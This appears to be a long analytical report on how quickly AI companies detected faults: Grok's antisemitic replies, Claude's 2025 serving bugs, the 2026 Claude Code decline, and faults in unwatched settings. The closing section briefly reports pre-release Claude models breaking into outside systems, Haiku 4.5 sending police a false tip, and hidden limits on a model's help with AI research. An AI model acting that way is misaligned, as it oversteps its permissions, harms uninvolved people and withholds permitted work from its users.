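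The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok under each dated version of its published prompts. Under a May prompt, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Under the 6 July prompt, it answered that the left had been linked to more incidents. The Decoder's summary of the tests, *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, adds that xAI restored a prompt allowing "politically incorrect" answers on 15 July. It does not mention the Hitler posts returning, which is weak evidence that the instruction was not enough by itself to cause them, though xAI had rebuilt other parts of the system by then. The Times measured political slant under published prompts, so its tests could not show what the retired instructions did.

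The timing is a bigger problem for xAI. Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025) reports that on 5 July Grok wrote that Jewish people "dominate leadership" in Hollywood studios and linked this to "progressive ideologies". The Algemeiner's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Promoted Antisemitic Conspiracy Trope After New Upgrade* cites a Gizmodo report from Sunday 6 July about the bot's strange behaviour. These replies came before the code change of 7 July, so that change cannot have caused them. The Hollywood reply also came before the Sunday instruction, so the explanation critics favour cannot account for it either.

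A few weeks earlier, in June, Grok had posted that claims of "Jewish control" of the media were antisemitic, according to eWeek. A single reply is a poor baseline, because a chatbot's answers vary and the user who got the Hollywood reply had asked a leading question. Still, the contrast is consistent with some change around 4 July, when Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". His announcement doesn't date the change exactly either, because he also promised an upgrade "in a few days", and it is unclear how much was already live.

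The measured duration of the fault depends heavily on which onset is chosen. Durations in the table run to 3:13 PM on 8 July, and all times are Pacific. Where only the day of onset is known, the table gives the shortest and longest possible durations.

| Possible onset | Evidence | Time until xAI disabled the bot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 July, about 11 PM | xAI's statement | about 16 hours |
| 6 July, 4:01 PM | New lines in the public system prompt | about 47 hours |
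| 5 July | Reply about Hollywood studios | 63 to 87 hours |
| 4 July | Musk's announcement | 87 to 111 hours |

Grok's antisemitic replies began by 5 July at the latest, and counting from then makes the 16 hours roughly four to five times as long. xAI's date fits if the fault is defined as the open praise of Hitler, since the posts that caused the outcry appeared on 8 July. A record could include both dates, with the fault beginning on 5 July and worsening on the night of 7 July. xAI may be right about what caused the outburst but have left the earlier replies unexplained. The fault may have begun even before 5 July, because the immigration-policy analyst Aaron Reichlin-Melnick, quoted by Axios, wrote that Grok had used "every damn time" hundreds of times and that this was not new.

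An archive of Grok's replies could in principle show when the antisemitic posts began. Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026), in *@GrokSet*, collected about 1.1 million posts from conversations involving the bot between March and early October 2025. But they warn that X may have removed the worst failures before they could collect them, and NPR reported that many of the July posts disappeared. They also halved their sampling in July, to about 150 conversations every six hours, or about 400 over the 16-hour window. Their automatic filter flagged 366 toxic replies over the seven months, which included 8 July, but classed none as an identity attack. Evidently much of what happened that day is missing from their results, either because the posts were gone or because the filter missed them.

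Gizmodo's Sunday report shows that the public noticed Grok's earlier replies before the date when xAI says it became aware of a problem. It is less clear who first noticed the outburst of 8 July. xAI wrote that "we observed" the bad responses, which could refer to a member of staff, an alarm or someone reading complaints. In its first public message, it instead wrote "since being made aware of the content". In its apology, reproduced in The Post Millennial's *Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic, racist posts* (2025), it thanked the X users "who provided feedback to identify the abuse". Burke (2025) also reports in *Musk's Grok chatbot at the center of antisemitic scandal* that users complained before the posts were removed. Users probably noticed first, but xAI has published no log that would confirm this.

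By its own dates, xAI took 7 to 13 hours to notice the problem, clearly less than OpenAI's one to three days. If the count starts on 5 July, xAI took 54 to 84 hours, which overlaps with OpenAI's range, so the two cases cannot be ranked.

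## Claude's three serving bugs, August to September 2025

In August 2025 some of Claude's answers got worse, and Anthropic took weeks to find out why. A single reply could rarely prove the decline, whereas one screenshot was enough to expose GPT-4o's flattery or Grok's praise of Hitler. Anthropic traced the problem to three separate bugs in its serving software, which it described on 17 September in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*. The postmortem gives more technical detail than Anthropic usually makes public, and outsiders can check some of the dates against the company's status notices from the same weeks.

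### Short requests on the wrong servers

In the summer of 2025 Anthropic was preparing to let Sonnet 4 read up to a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once, and it configured some servers for these long inputs. From 5 August its routing software mistakenly sent some short requests to those servers. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. After the load-balancing change of 29 August, the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

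Anthropic did not explain why a server configured for long inputs gives worse answers to short ones, and the explanations others have offered are guesses. Kellogg (2025), in *Anthropic full postmortem*, presumed that those servers ran a version of the model with different training. A commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, suggested that the servers might compress or discard part of the conversation to save memory.

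The share of requests that were misrouted also depended on where a customer bought Claude. On Amazon's cloud service, Bedrock, it peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests. On Google's Vertex AI it stayed below 0.0004%, or one request in 250,000. A Vertex customer could therefore truthfully report that Claude was fine on the same day that a customer of Anthropic's own service found it much worse.

The routing was also "sticky", meaning the system was likely to send a user's follow-up messages to the server that had answered the earlier request. Users sent to the wrong server therefore tended to stay there.

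If 1,000 people each send 100 requests and 0.8% of the 100,000 requests go to the wrong servers, random routing would give a typical user one bad answer or none. Perfectly sticky routing would send the same 800 bad answers to just eight people, 100 each. The other 992 would see no problem themselves and would have little reason to believe the eight who complained. The real system was somewhere between these extremes.

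About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. This share can be much higher than 0.8% because a programming session involves many requests. Even if a steady 0.8% of requests had been misrouted at random, someone who sent 45 requests would have had a 30% chance of at least one error. In the Hacker News discussion of *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, one commenter argued that one bad message is "basically nothing", while another called 30% "a huge bug". Anthropic didn't publish how many bad answers each affected person received, so nobody outside the company can settle the argument.

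The correction of 4 September reached all of Anthropic's own platform and Vertex AI by 16 September, and Bedrock two days later. (The postmortem is dated the 17th, so the Bedrock date was either a forecast or a later edit.)

### Thai characters in English answers

On 25 August Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to the TPU servers behind its own API. A performance optimization occasionally assigned a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context. People who asked a question in English might see a Thai greeting in the middle of the reply, and programmers might see obvious syntax errors in their code.

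This corruption bug affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 from 25 to 28 August and Sonnet 4 from 25 August to 2 September, according to the postmortem. It did not affect Bedrock or Vertex AI customers.

Anthropic seems to have admitted part of this almost at once. IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025) preserves a notice the company posted at 17:02 UTC on 29 August. Anthropic wrote that a change to its "inference stack", the software that runs the model, had made Opus 4.1 give worse answers to some requests from 17:30 on 25 August to 02:00 on 28 August. The notice mentions malformed responses and trouble with tools in Claude Code but no foreign characters. The dates and models match those of the corruption bug so closely that the two are probably the same fault. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, put the duration at 56.5 hours and thought the notice remarkable because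 such complaints often turn out to be unfounded.

Anthropic's notice and its postmortem differ on when the fault ended for Opus 4. According to the notice, Anthropic was still rolling that model back on the afternoon of 29 August and did not close the incident until 02:12 on the 30th. Opus 4 may therefore have kept giving corrupted answers for a day or two after the end date in the postmortem. Sonnet 4 kept the faulty configuration until 2 September, five days after Anthropic removed it from Opus 4.1. The company appears to have treated the fault as a problem with particular models and removed it from them one at a time, although the cause lay in servers that the models shared.

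### The likeliest word goes missing

To choose the next token, Claude calculates a probability for every candidate, then picks one at random from the most likely candidates, which together make up 99% or 99.9% of the total probability. The models are too large for a single chip, so dozens of chips share the calculation and must exchange data to rank the candidates. Anthropic sped this up with a function called approximate top-k, which finds the most likely tokens but may make mistakes among the unlikely ones.

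In December 2024 engineers discovered that the version of Claude running on Google's TPU chips sometimes dropped the most likely token at a temperature of zero, the setting at which the model should always choose that token. They added a workaround, and by 11 August 2025 they had traced the problem to rounding. Anthropic calculated the probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but XLA, the compiler for TPUs, converted some steps to 32 bits because the chips run those faster.

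Mixing 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic can make two parts of a program disagree. In the 16-bit format that Anthropic used, the probabilities of two tokens, 0.4125 and 0.4120, both round to about 0.4121. A step that works in 16 bits then treats the tokens as tied, while a step that works in 32 bits ranks one above the other. When the steps disagreed about which token was most probable, the most probable token could disappear from the list.

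Anthropic released rewritten code on 26 August that dealt with the rounding, and removed the workaround, which it considered no longer necessary. The workaround had also been hiding a fault in approximate top-k, which returned completely wrong results for some model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together). A model that gave "Paris" a 95% probability as the next word might lose "Paris" and have to pick from the words that shared the remaining 5%.

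Engineers found this compiler bug frustrating to pin down because it appeared and disappeared depending on which operations ran before and after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the same code gave correct results on an ordinary processor.

Anthropic first saw the bug's effects in Haiku 3.5 and rolled that model back on 4 September. It later noticed that users' complaints about Opus 3 matched the same bug, and rolled that model back on 12 September. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled that model back too, as a precaution. Engineers eventually replaced the approximate function with an exact ranking, which was no longer as slow as before, and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

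Similar faults occur outside Anthropic. *Ekka* (2026) analyses 70 silent errors in open-source serving software such as vLLM. Many of them lowered benchmark scores while the text still looked normal. The paper attributes 24.5% of the 70 errors to specialised low-level code and 19.4% purely to numerical precision, with no mistake in the program's logic.

### Dates and lags

Anthropic has not published the dates when its engineers confirmed each bug, so the table measures detection lag up to the first fix. Anthropic gives both 25 and 26 August as the start of the compiler bug, and both 4 and 5 September as its end in Haiku 3.5, so those rows could be off by a day or two.

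| Fault and model | Onset | First repair | Longest possible detection lag | First public admission | Onset to admission |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routing, Sonnet 4 | 5 Aug | 4 Sept | 30 days | 9 Sept | 35 days |
| Corruption, Opus 4.1 | 25 Aug | 28 Aug | 56.5 hours | 29 Aug | 4 days |
| Corruption, Sonnet 4 | 25 Aug | 2 Sept | 8 days | 17 Sept | 23 days |
| Compiler, Haiku 3.5 | 26 Aug | 4 Sept | 9 days | 9 Sept | 14 days |
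| Compiler, Opus 3 | 26 Aug | 12 Sept | 17 days | 12 Sept | 17 days |

The earliest complaints date from early August, so the first signal of the routing bug may have come within days of its onset, though some of those complaints may have been unrelated. More persistent complaints led Anthropic to start investigating in late August, but according to its notice, it opened an incident only in the week of 1 to 7 September. Engineers probably looked into the reports informally before then. If Anthropic became aware of the bug when it opened the incident, the detection lag was 27 to 30 days and the acknowledgement lag was another five to eight.

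Journalists were asking Anthropic about the problems by then. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms technical bugs after weeks of complaints* (2025) records that the outlet had approached the company the week before, and that its own developers had also noticed problems with Claude.

The acknowledgement angered some paying customers more than the bugs did. *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025), a post on the blog I Like Kill Nerds by a customer who mentions paying $200 a month, complains that Anthropic stayed silent while its users' forums filled with cancellation posts. It notes that the notice appeared only after OpenAI's Sam Altman had shared a screenshot of those complaints. This timing doesn't prove that Altman's post prompted the notice, since Anthropic had by then been repairing the bugs for about a week. Anthropic was still slow to tell customers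 what it knew, as it had corrected the routing code five days before it said anything about the fault.

The row for corrupted Sonnet 4 answers looks even worse. Anthropic's 9 September notice, *Model output quality*, covers two bugs. Their models and dates match the routing and compiler faults, so customers who found Chinese characters in their Sonnet 4 code in late August apparently got no official explanation until 17 September, 15 days after the repair.

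None of the three bugs explains poor answers from Opus 4.1 after 28 August. The I Like Kill Nerds post described the model as unusable, and on 9 September Anthropic was still investigating reports about it. Either the users who complained were mistaken, or Anthropic did not find the cause.

### Anthropic's reasons for the delay

Anthropic gave several reasons for finding the bugs late, and some of them fit only part of the period. One was that the bugs caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, which together looked like random decline. But only the routing bug was active from 5 to 24 August, so overlap between the bugs cannot explain the delay during those 20 days. It probably slowed the work afterwards, particularly between 26 August and 2 September, when all three were active.

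The low share of affected requests better explains the delay in the early weeks. Anthropic's evaluations did not pick up the decline users were reporting, and the company later judged that it had relied too heavily on noisy tests. Sticky routing may have made the decline harder for testers to detect, because a test run that started on a correct server would probably have stayed there.

Anthropic also said that Claude's ability to recover from isolated mistakes made the bugs harder to detect. If a stray character breaks a program, Claude can run the program, read the error message and correct the line. An evaluation that scores only the finished program then records a success, even though a user watching the session would have seen the mistake.

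An invented example shows how much this can hide. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, the bug spoils 2% of steps, and Claude repairs 90% of the spoiled ones. About 33% of tasks then contain at least one visible mistake (1 − 0.98²⁰), but the bug causes only about 4% of tasks to fail (1 − 0.998²⁰). Users would complain about the mistakes, but the evaluation would measure only the failures, which are few enough to pass for ordinary variation between runs.

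The company also cited the privacy controls described earlier, which kept engineers from examining many of the answers people were complaining about. That is less convincing as an explanation for the routing bug, because finding it did not require reading anybody's messages. Anthropic described no automatic check comparing each request's length with the type of server that handled it, but if it recorded both, such a check could have revealed short requests on long-context servers.

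The last reason is the clearest organisational failure. Staff knew complaints were increasing but had no clear way to connect them with recent changes to the service. They did not at first suspect the load-balancing change of 29 August because it was routine maintenance. Anthropic had also just published its explanation for the trouble with Opus, and some staff may have thought the new complaints were about the same problem.

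Many developers would have struggled with these bugs. Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind, quoted by InfoQ, wondered whether running Claude on three kinds of chip was worth slower development and a worse customer experience. Todd Underwood, Anthropic's head of reliability, apologised for what he called "a rough summer" and said the company had already had capacity and reliability problems through much of July and August. Engineers dealing with those problems had less time for vague reports that Claude seemed duller.

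### Promised remedies and their critics

Anthropic promised to develop evaluations that distinguish more reliably between working and broken versions of its serving software, to run quality evaluations continuously on the live service, where the routing error had occurred, and to build tools that help engineers investigate complaints without weakening users' privacy. It added checks for unexpected characters to its release process. It also asked users to keep reporting bad answers through the thumbs-down button or the "/bug" command in Claude Code.

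Critics thought Anthropic's plan relied too much on the kind of test that had just failed. In the Hacker News discussion, the commenter deepdarkforest summed up the plan as "even more frequent vibe checking". Mike Hearn, in a comment quoted by InfoQ, was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which are small automatic tests that check one piece of code against a known answer. The program Anthropic published to demonstrate the compiler bug only prints its results for a person to inspect.

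That jibe doesn't apply to the new check for stray characters, which gives a definite answer. But Hearn's objection is strong. A test can check whether software picked the ten largest numbers in a list, or sent a short request to the right type of server, without relying on anyone's judgement of whether a sentence is good. Such tests also avoid the randomness of a model's answers.

Roune, who led the software work on the third generation of Google's TPUs, makes a similar case in *Testing and Benchmarking of AI Compilers*. He classes the compiler bug as an "intermittent correctness bug", which he considers the worst kind because the system gives wrong results only some of the time and reports no error. He thinks approximate top-k had not been tested enough, which makes XLA's developers at Google partly responsible, along with Anthropic.

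Roune recommends also running each operation on a simple, slow implementation and comparing the results, and automatically turning each test into many more complicated ones whose correct results stay the same. The first method suits the compiler bug, since the faulty function gave the right answer on an ordinary processor. The second would have improved the odds of testing one of the batch sizes that triggered it. Both could still miss a bug that vanishes when a neighbouring operation changes, and Roune concedes that bugs get past even XLA's test suite, which he considers the most comprehensive of any compiler of its kind.

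The promised evaluations did not prevent a similar delay the following spring. Anthropic wrote that its evaluations again failed at first to reproduce the problems Claude Code users were reporting. Those problems came from the harness and the system prompt, so they did not directly test the remedies for serving bugs.

Other critics wanted more disclosure. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, welcomed the detail in the postmortem, but Kellogg called it the minimum level of transparency. Anthropic did not give the share of requests affected by the corruption and compiler bugs, so outsiders cannot calculate the total damage. I Like Kill Nerds had asked for exact causes and dates, refunds, and a public dashboard of Claude's scores on coding tests. In the postmortem, Anthropic gave most of the causes and dates but did not offer refunds or a dashboard.

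## The decline of Claude Code, March to April 2026

Less than six months after promising more sensitive checks, Anthropic made the first of three changes that left Claude Code worse at programming. Willison (2026) noted that the models did not cause the decline, because all three changes were in the harness. The changes also affected Claude Cowork and the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, but not customers who called the API directly.

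Anthropic published its account on 23 April 2026, 50 days after the first change. The table uses the company's dates.

| Change | Onset | Reversed or fixed | Days live | Days from onset to public account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lower reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April | 34 | 50 |
| Earlier reasoning deleted | 26 March | 10 April | 15 | 28 |
| Length limit on replies | 16 April | 20 April | 4 | 7 |

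The number of days that the deleted reasoning and the length limit were each live is an upper bound on how long Anthropic took to notice the problem. The 34 days of lowered effort are not a detection lag, because Anthropic made that change on purpose and told users about it.

### The effort setting

When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, Claude Code ran it at high effort by default. Some users complained that the model thought for so long that the program seemed to freeze. In the company's tests, medium effort was slightly worse on most tasks but much faster, so Anthropic made it the default. In the release notes, copied in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68*, Anthropic called medium effort "the sweet spot between speed and thoroughness" and explained how to change the setting.

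Anthropic already knew about this change, and its own tests had shown the loss of quality, but it misjudged how much the loss would matter to its customers. Relying on an average can make this mistake easy. Suppose 90% of tasks turn out equally well at either setting, but the success rate on the other 10%, the hard ones, falls from 60% to 40%. The overall success rate drops by only two percentage points, which seems acceptable in exchange for speed. But for a customer who does only hard tasks, the failure rate rises from 40% to 60%.

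Anthropic then made the setting more prominent, and most people still left it on medium. Some may have been content with it, but others had not noticed the change. Replying to a post by Boris Cherny (bcherny), the head of Claude Code, one user wrote that they learned of the new default only after the quality of output "nosedived", and that they lost perhaps a day's work. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reported that people on the Pro versions of Cowork and the Claude desktop app could not change the default.

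Detection lag therefore accounts for at most part of the 34 days. Anthropic was slow to see that its notice had not reached everyone, which was a failure of detection. A better monitor would hardly have shortened the rest, because customers began complaining soon after the change.

The 34-day figure is also too low for many subscribers. The 7 April release restored high effort only for Team and Enterprise customers and for people using an API key or another company's cloud (NewReleases, *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.94*). Pro and Max subscribers on the 4.6 models got it back in version 2.1.117 (NewReleases, *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.117*), which Anthropic dates to the week of 20 to 24 April. For Max subscribers who stayed on Opus 4.6, medium effort lasted 47 to 51 days. Anthropic's public account gives 7 April as the date of the reversal and version 2.1.116 as the one by which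 it had resolved all three problems, but these subscribers did not get high effort back until 2.1.117.

### Reasoning deleted on every turn

Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation, so that when Claude edits a second file it can still read why it changed the first. Processing a long conversation is expensive, so Anthropic stores recently processed text in a cache, which makes the next request cheaper and faster. The cache expires after a period of inactivity, and a customer who returns after that pays to have the whole conversation processed again.

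On 26 March Anthropic released a change to reduce that cost. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, Claude Code was meant to delete the old reasoning once and then keep new reasoning as usual. Because of a bug, it kept deleting reasoning at every turn and saved only the latest block. For example, in a session with one block of reasoning per turn and a long break after turn 10, Claude should have had 20 blocks by turn 30, from turns 10 to 29, but it had only one. If the customer sent a message while Claude was using a tool, Claude also lost the reasoning behind its current task. It kept working, but it repeated itself and made odd choices of tool.

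The deletions also stopped Claude Code from reusing the cached text. If cached text counts for a tenth as much as new text, each turn of a 100,000-token conversation uses 10,000 tokens of a customer's allowance with the cache and 100,000 without it. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints that customers were reaching their usage limits too fast.

Those complaints were a second clue to the bug, but staff could reasonably have blamed either of two other changes. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic had announced on the same day, 26 March, that subscribers would use up their session limits faster at busy hours, and it expected about 7% of users to hit limits they would not have hit before. On 6 March it had also shortened how long it kept some cached text. Anthropic has not said whether staff did blame these changes, or whether its own cache figures changed when the bug went live.

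### Why the checks missed it

The faulty change passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and trials by staff. Anthropic gives three main reasons.

The bug appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour. Anthropic called this a corner case, but some customers routinely left sessions idle that long. devtake's *Anthropic admits three Claude Code bugs quietly tanked quality for six weeks* reports that Willison had 11 sessions open when he read the company's account and did much of his prompting in stale ones. A commenter on Anthropic's account described leaving sessions for hours or days before resuming them.

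Sessions that people return to are probably longer than average, so the share of sessions with the bug understates the share of requests affected. Suppose one session in ten includes a long break and runs to 60 requests, 40 of them after the break, while the other nine have 20 requests each. Then 10% of sessions have the bug, but it affects 40 of 240 requests, or about 17%. Anthropic did not publish the true share.

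The bug also arose from the interaction between Claude Code's handling of the conversation, the API and the model's extended reasoning, so a reviewer looking at only one of them could miss it. Anthropic later reran its automated reviewer on the faulty code. With access to the other relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but the company already knew the code had a bug and did not report how many false alarms the reviewer raises on sound code. Opus 4.7 reached customers only on 16 April, six days after the fix.

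Two experiments hid the bug from the people looking for it. One changed how the servers queued messages and ran only inside Anthropic. The other changed how Claude Code displays reasoning. It suppressed the bug in most sessions in the terminal, the text window where programmers usually run the tool, so staff missed the bug even when they tested the public version. Anthropic's promise that more employees will use the exact public version would not have solved that problem by itself.

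The display change may be the one Cherny told customers in early April affected only the interface. If so, he could have been right that it did not change the model's reasoning, even though it determined who encountered the bug.

Anthropic took "over a week" to find and confirm the cause. If that period began when the bug appeared, nobody was sure of the cause before 2 April. If it began when the investigation of this particular bug started, somebody suspected a bug by about 2 April. Either way, the detection lag was at most 15 days. The company had been looking into complaints since early March, three weeks before the bug existed, so the new complaints were hard to tell apart from the many earlier ones.

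### The 25-word limit

Opus 4.7 tends to write long responses. Before its release on 16 April, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100, unless the task needed more. Staff tested the prompt for several weeks, and scores did not fall on any evaluation they ran. The 16 April entries in Anthropic's changelog do not mention the limit, so customers who noticed shorter or poorer work could not have found the reason there.

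Engineers found the problem while investigating earlier complaints. They removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and scored the results on a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the limit in its release of 20 April. The original tests had run for a long time but were too narrow, and another month of them would probably still have found no problem.

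A drop in one evaluation out of many can easily happen by chance. If each of 20 evaluations has a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). But scores on the same evaluation fell for two models, which is much less likely to be chance. If the two models' results were independent, the chance that any of the 20 evaluations would give a false alarm for both is about 5%. Anthropic has not said how many evaluations it ran or how much the score normally varies. Withdrawing one line of text was easy, so the evidence didn't need to be overwhelming.

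The four-day period was the shortest of the three, partly by luck. Engineers were already searching for the causes of a decline when the length limit went live. If Anthropic had added the same limit in January, when nobody was searching, it might have stayed in place much longer.

### What staff said in public

Anthropic's staff answered complaints throughout this period, mostly by pointing to the effort setting. On 6 March Cherny reminded users on X that they could change it. On 2 April Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at AMD, posted an analysis of her session logs on GitHub. Cherny thanked her about four days later but thought she had probably misread some of the data, because Claude Code had stopped showing users the full reasoning. He named two changes that could have affected quality, the medium default and a February change that let the model decide how long to think. He did not mention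 the deletion bug, which was still affecting users, and may not have known about it.

He also promised to test high effort for Team and Enterprise customers, and Anthropic made that change on 7 April. He answered "This is false" to the accusation that the company had secretly weakened Claude Code, pointing out that the changelog and a message in the product had both announced the medium default. His answer was fair about the effort setting, but it did not cover a bug that nobody had announced.

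The statements after the fix are harder to defend. Anthropic fixed the deletion bug on 10 April. On 11 April Thariq Shihipar, a member of its technical staff, wrote that the company does not degrade its models to cope with demand and that it had found no evidence for the strongest claims about quality. If "strongest" meant deliberate sabotage, he was right. But a customer who had complained of forgetfulness would have taken his statement as a denial of a problem whose cause engineers had fixed the day before. He may not have known about the fix.

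Fortune got no on-the-record answers to its questions for its 14 April article. Two days later, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), Anthropic responded to questions about the complaints by citing Cherny's post of 6 March, which was nearly six weeks old. By then Anthropic had reversed the effort change for its business customers and fixed the deletion bug. Axios also raised the theory that users had got used to the tool and begun to notice its flaws.

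Anthropic published its full account 13 days after it fixed the deletion bug and three days after it withdrew the length limit. It also reset every subscriber's usage limits to partly make up for the allowance that the bug had wasted. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a statement in which the company rejected the charge that it had not been transparent, saying it had now documented the causes in full. The article also quotes Dave Kennedy, head of the security firm TrustedSec, as saying that "a month to get this out is crummy."

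Many customers suspected that Anthropic had lowered quality to save computing power. The company denied this but conceded in the same statement that demand had strained its infrastructure. Medium effort did use fewer tokens, and Anthropic gave this as one reason for choosing it, but presented the saving as a benefit to users. The deletion bug made requests more expensive to serve, so it makes little sense as a way to save money.

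LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argues that developers need information during an incident, not just a detailed explanation weeks later. Its claim that Anthropic "silently" degraded the tool for seven weeks is too strong for the effort change, which the company announced the day it was made. The criticism is fair for the deletion bug. In September 2025, Anthropic at least admitted two of its serving bugs on its status page eight days before it published the full explanation.

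### Which lessons of 2025 Anthropic had applied

The company wrote that it was "able to immediately confirm" that the API and the serving software were sound. Faults there had caused its previous trouble, in 2025, and it had spent weeks looking for them. Its promised evaluations of the live service may have helped this time, though it did not say so.

The wider lesson, that a product can be faulty even when it scores well on tests, had not carried over to the harness. The two unannounced faults were in Claude Code's memory handling and its system prompt, which tests run through the API do not cover.

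Anthropic also still had trouble connecting complaints with particular changes. It explained that the three changes affected different customers on different schedules, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. It had said much the same about the serving bugs, and the explanation has the same weakness. Overlap cannot account for the first 22 days, from 4 to 26 March, because only the effort change was live then.

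Customer feedback worked better. In 2025 the company asked users to keep reporting bad answers from inside Claude Code. In 2026 it said that users who did so, or who posted examples engineers could reproduce, had made the fixes possible.

The deletion bug lasted at most 15 days before Anthropic fixed it, compared with up to 30 days for the routing bug of 2025. Customers waited 28 days for a full explanation of the deletion bug, compared with 43 days for the routing bug. Two bugs in different software are too few to show that Anthropic had become faster.

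Anthropic's new promises closely match the 2026 faults. It will run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and will keep measuring the effect of individual lines. It will restrict instructions written for one model to that model, because the length limit for Opus 4.7 also affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Its automated code reviewer will see more of the surrounding code. A longer trial would help with the deletion bug, though, only if someone separately examined sessions that had been idle for an hour.

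### Later in 2026

Similar bugs kept turning up. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.267 Major Updates* (2026), a summary of a September release, lists 39 bug fixes, eight of them for bugs that made Claude Code discard cached text or reasoning. The summary does not give the bugs' start dates or the number of customers affected, so outsiders cannot calculate a lag for any bug or tell whether answers got noticeably worse. Eight fixes at once could mean that this part of the code was still prone to bugs, or that engineers had started searching it properly.

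MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers' AI projects* (2026) reports that Anthropic denied in November having trained Claude to sabotage customers' work, but admitted that in June it had hidden limits on the help its Fable 5 model gave with AI research. Anthropic had set these limits itself, so only its customers had to find out about them. Unlike the users of Claude Code in March, they had no release note to check.

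## Faults that no customer was placed to report

Claude Code's customers could see that the tool had got worse, but during 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also disclosed faults in places where no customer was present, such as tests of unreleased models and the platforms where contractors rate a model's answers. Most of the outsiders affected did not know that an AI system was involved. The companies had the evidence in stored transcripts, but nobody read the relevant ones for weeks or months.

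In most of these cases, the faulty session produced a transcript as it ran, so the first signal came at the onset. The detection lag is roughly how long that transcript went unread. The table lists Anthropic's cases, none of which was a fault in a product that customers were using. Where Anthropic gave only the month, the lag is a range.

| Fault | Where it happened | Onset | Discovery | Detection lag | Anthropic's account |
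| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biological safeguards did not run | Contractor platforms, in daily use | May 2025 | April 2026 | about 11 months | 14 Aug 2026 |
| Contractors misused access to models | Contractor platforms, in daily use | Several weeks before discovery | April 2026 | several weeks | 14 Aug 2026 |
| Early Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems | Pre-release test | January 2026 | August 2026 | 6 to 8 months | 9 Sept 2026 |
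| Three other models broke into outside systems | Pre-release tests | April 2026 (earliest) | 24 July 2026 | 85 to 114 days (earliest) | 30 July 2026 |
| Haiku 4.5 sent police a false tip | Internal test of a model already on sale | 18 July 2026 | 28 Sept 2026 | 72 days | 9 Oct 2026 |

### Safeguards that did not run for contractors

Anthropic uses contractors, hired and vetted by outside vendors, to talk with its models and judge the answers. Since May 2025 it has released some models with classifiers, separate programs that check conversations and block help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which covers Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, those classifiers failed to run on any contractor platform traffic until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access in that time and generated around 133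 million exchanges.

The cause was a setting meant only for Anthropic's internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so conversations that should have been flagged never reached a reviewer. An engineer who checked the log would have found it empty, just as it would be if every contractor had behaved well.

An empty log can still be a warning to someone who knows roughly how many flags to expect. Claude Sonnet 5 later read everything the contractors had written for Anthropic and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk, or between three and four a day over eleven months. If working classifiers had raised flags at a similar rate, a week without any would have been very unlikely. But real flags would probably have come in bursts, since most of the 1,197 came from Anthropic's own staff or from deliberate red teaming. A more reliable check is to send the platform a harmless test message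 that the classifier is set to block, and see whether it is blocked.

The review found no clearly concerning misuse. Of the 1,197 transcripts, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62 in full, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. Anthropic conceded in a footnote that before April 2026 a dangerous person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Such a person's conversations would most likely be among the 378 red-teaming transcripts, of which staff read only 30.

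If a tenth of those 378 were real misuse, there was only about a 4% chance that a random sample of 30 would miss all of it, so widespread misuse is unlikely. If only five were, staff would have missed all five about 66% of the time. Anthropic also argues that the gap did little harm because most of the conversations were short. But it wrote that the discovery raised its estimate of how likely other, similar problems were.

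Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026, when the safeguards had been off for about nine months. That report did not consider the contractor platforms as a source of risk. The company has since raised its February rating of the risk from "very low" to "low", a correction that ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) calls "quiet".

The Next Web does not report what led Anthropic to the faulty setting. The company learned of the contractors' misuse in the same month and on the same platforms, so one investigation may have exposed the other, but that is a guess. Another 15 to 19 weeks passed before the company publicly described the gap. Even a model needs time to read 133 million exchanges, and Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports only every three to six months.

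### An outside tip and a 90-minute response

In April 2026, an outside tip alerted Anthropic that people were using its models without permission. The company confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors had obtained access beyond their assigned work. The access had been open for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, running without the biological classifiers.

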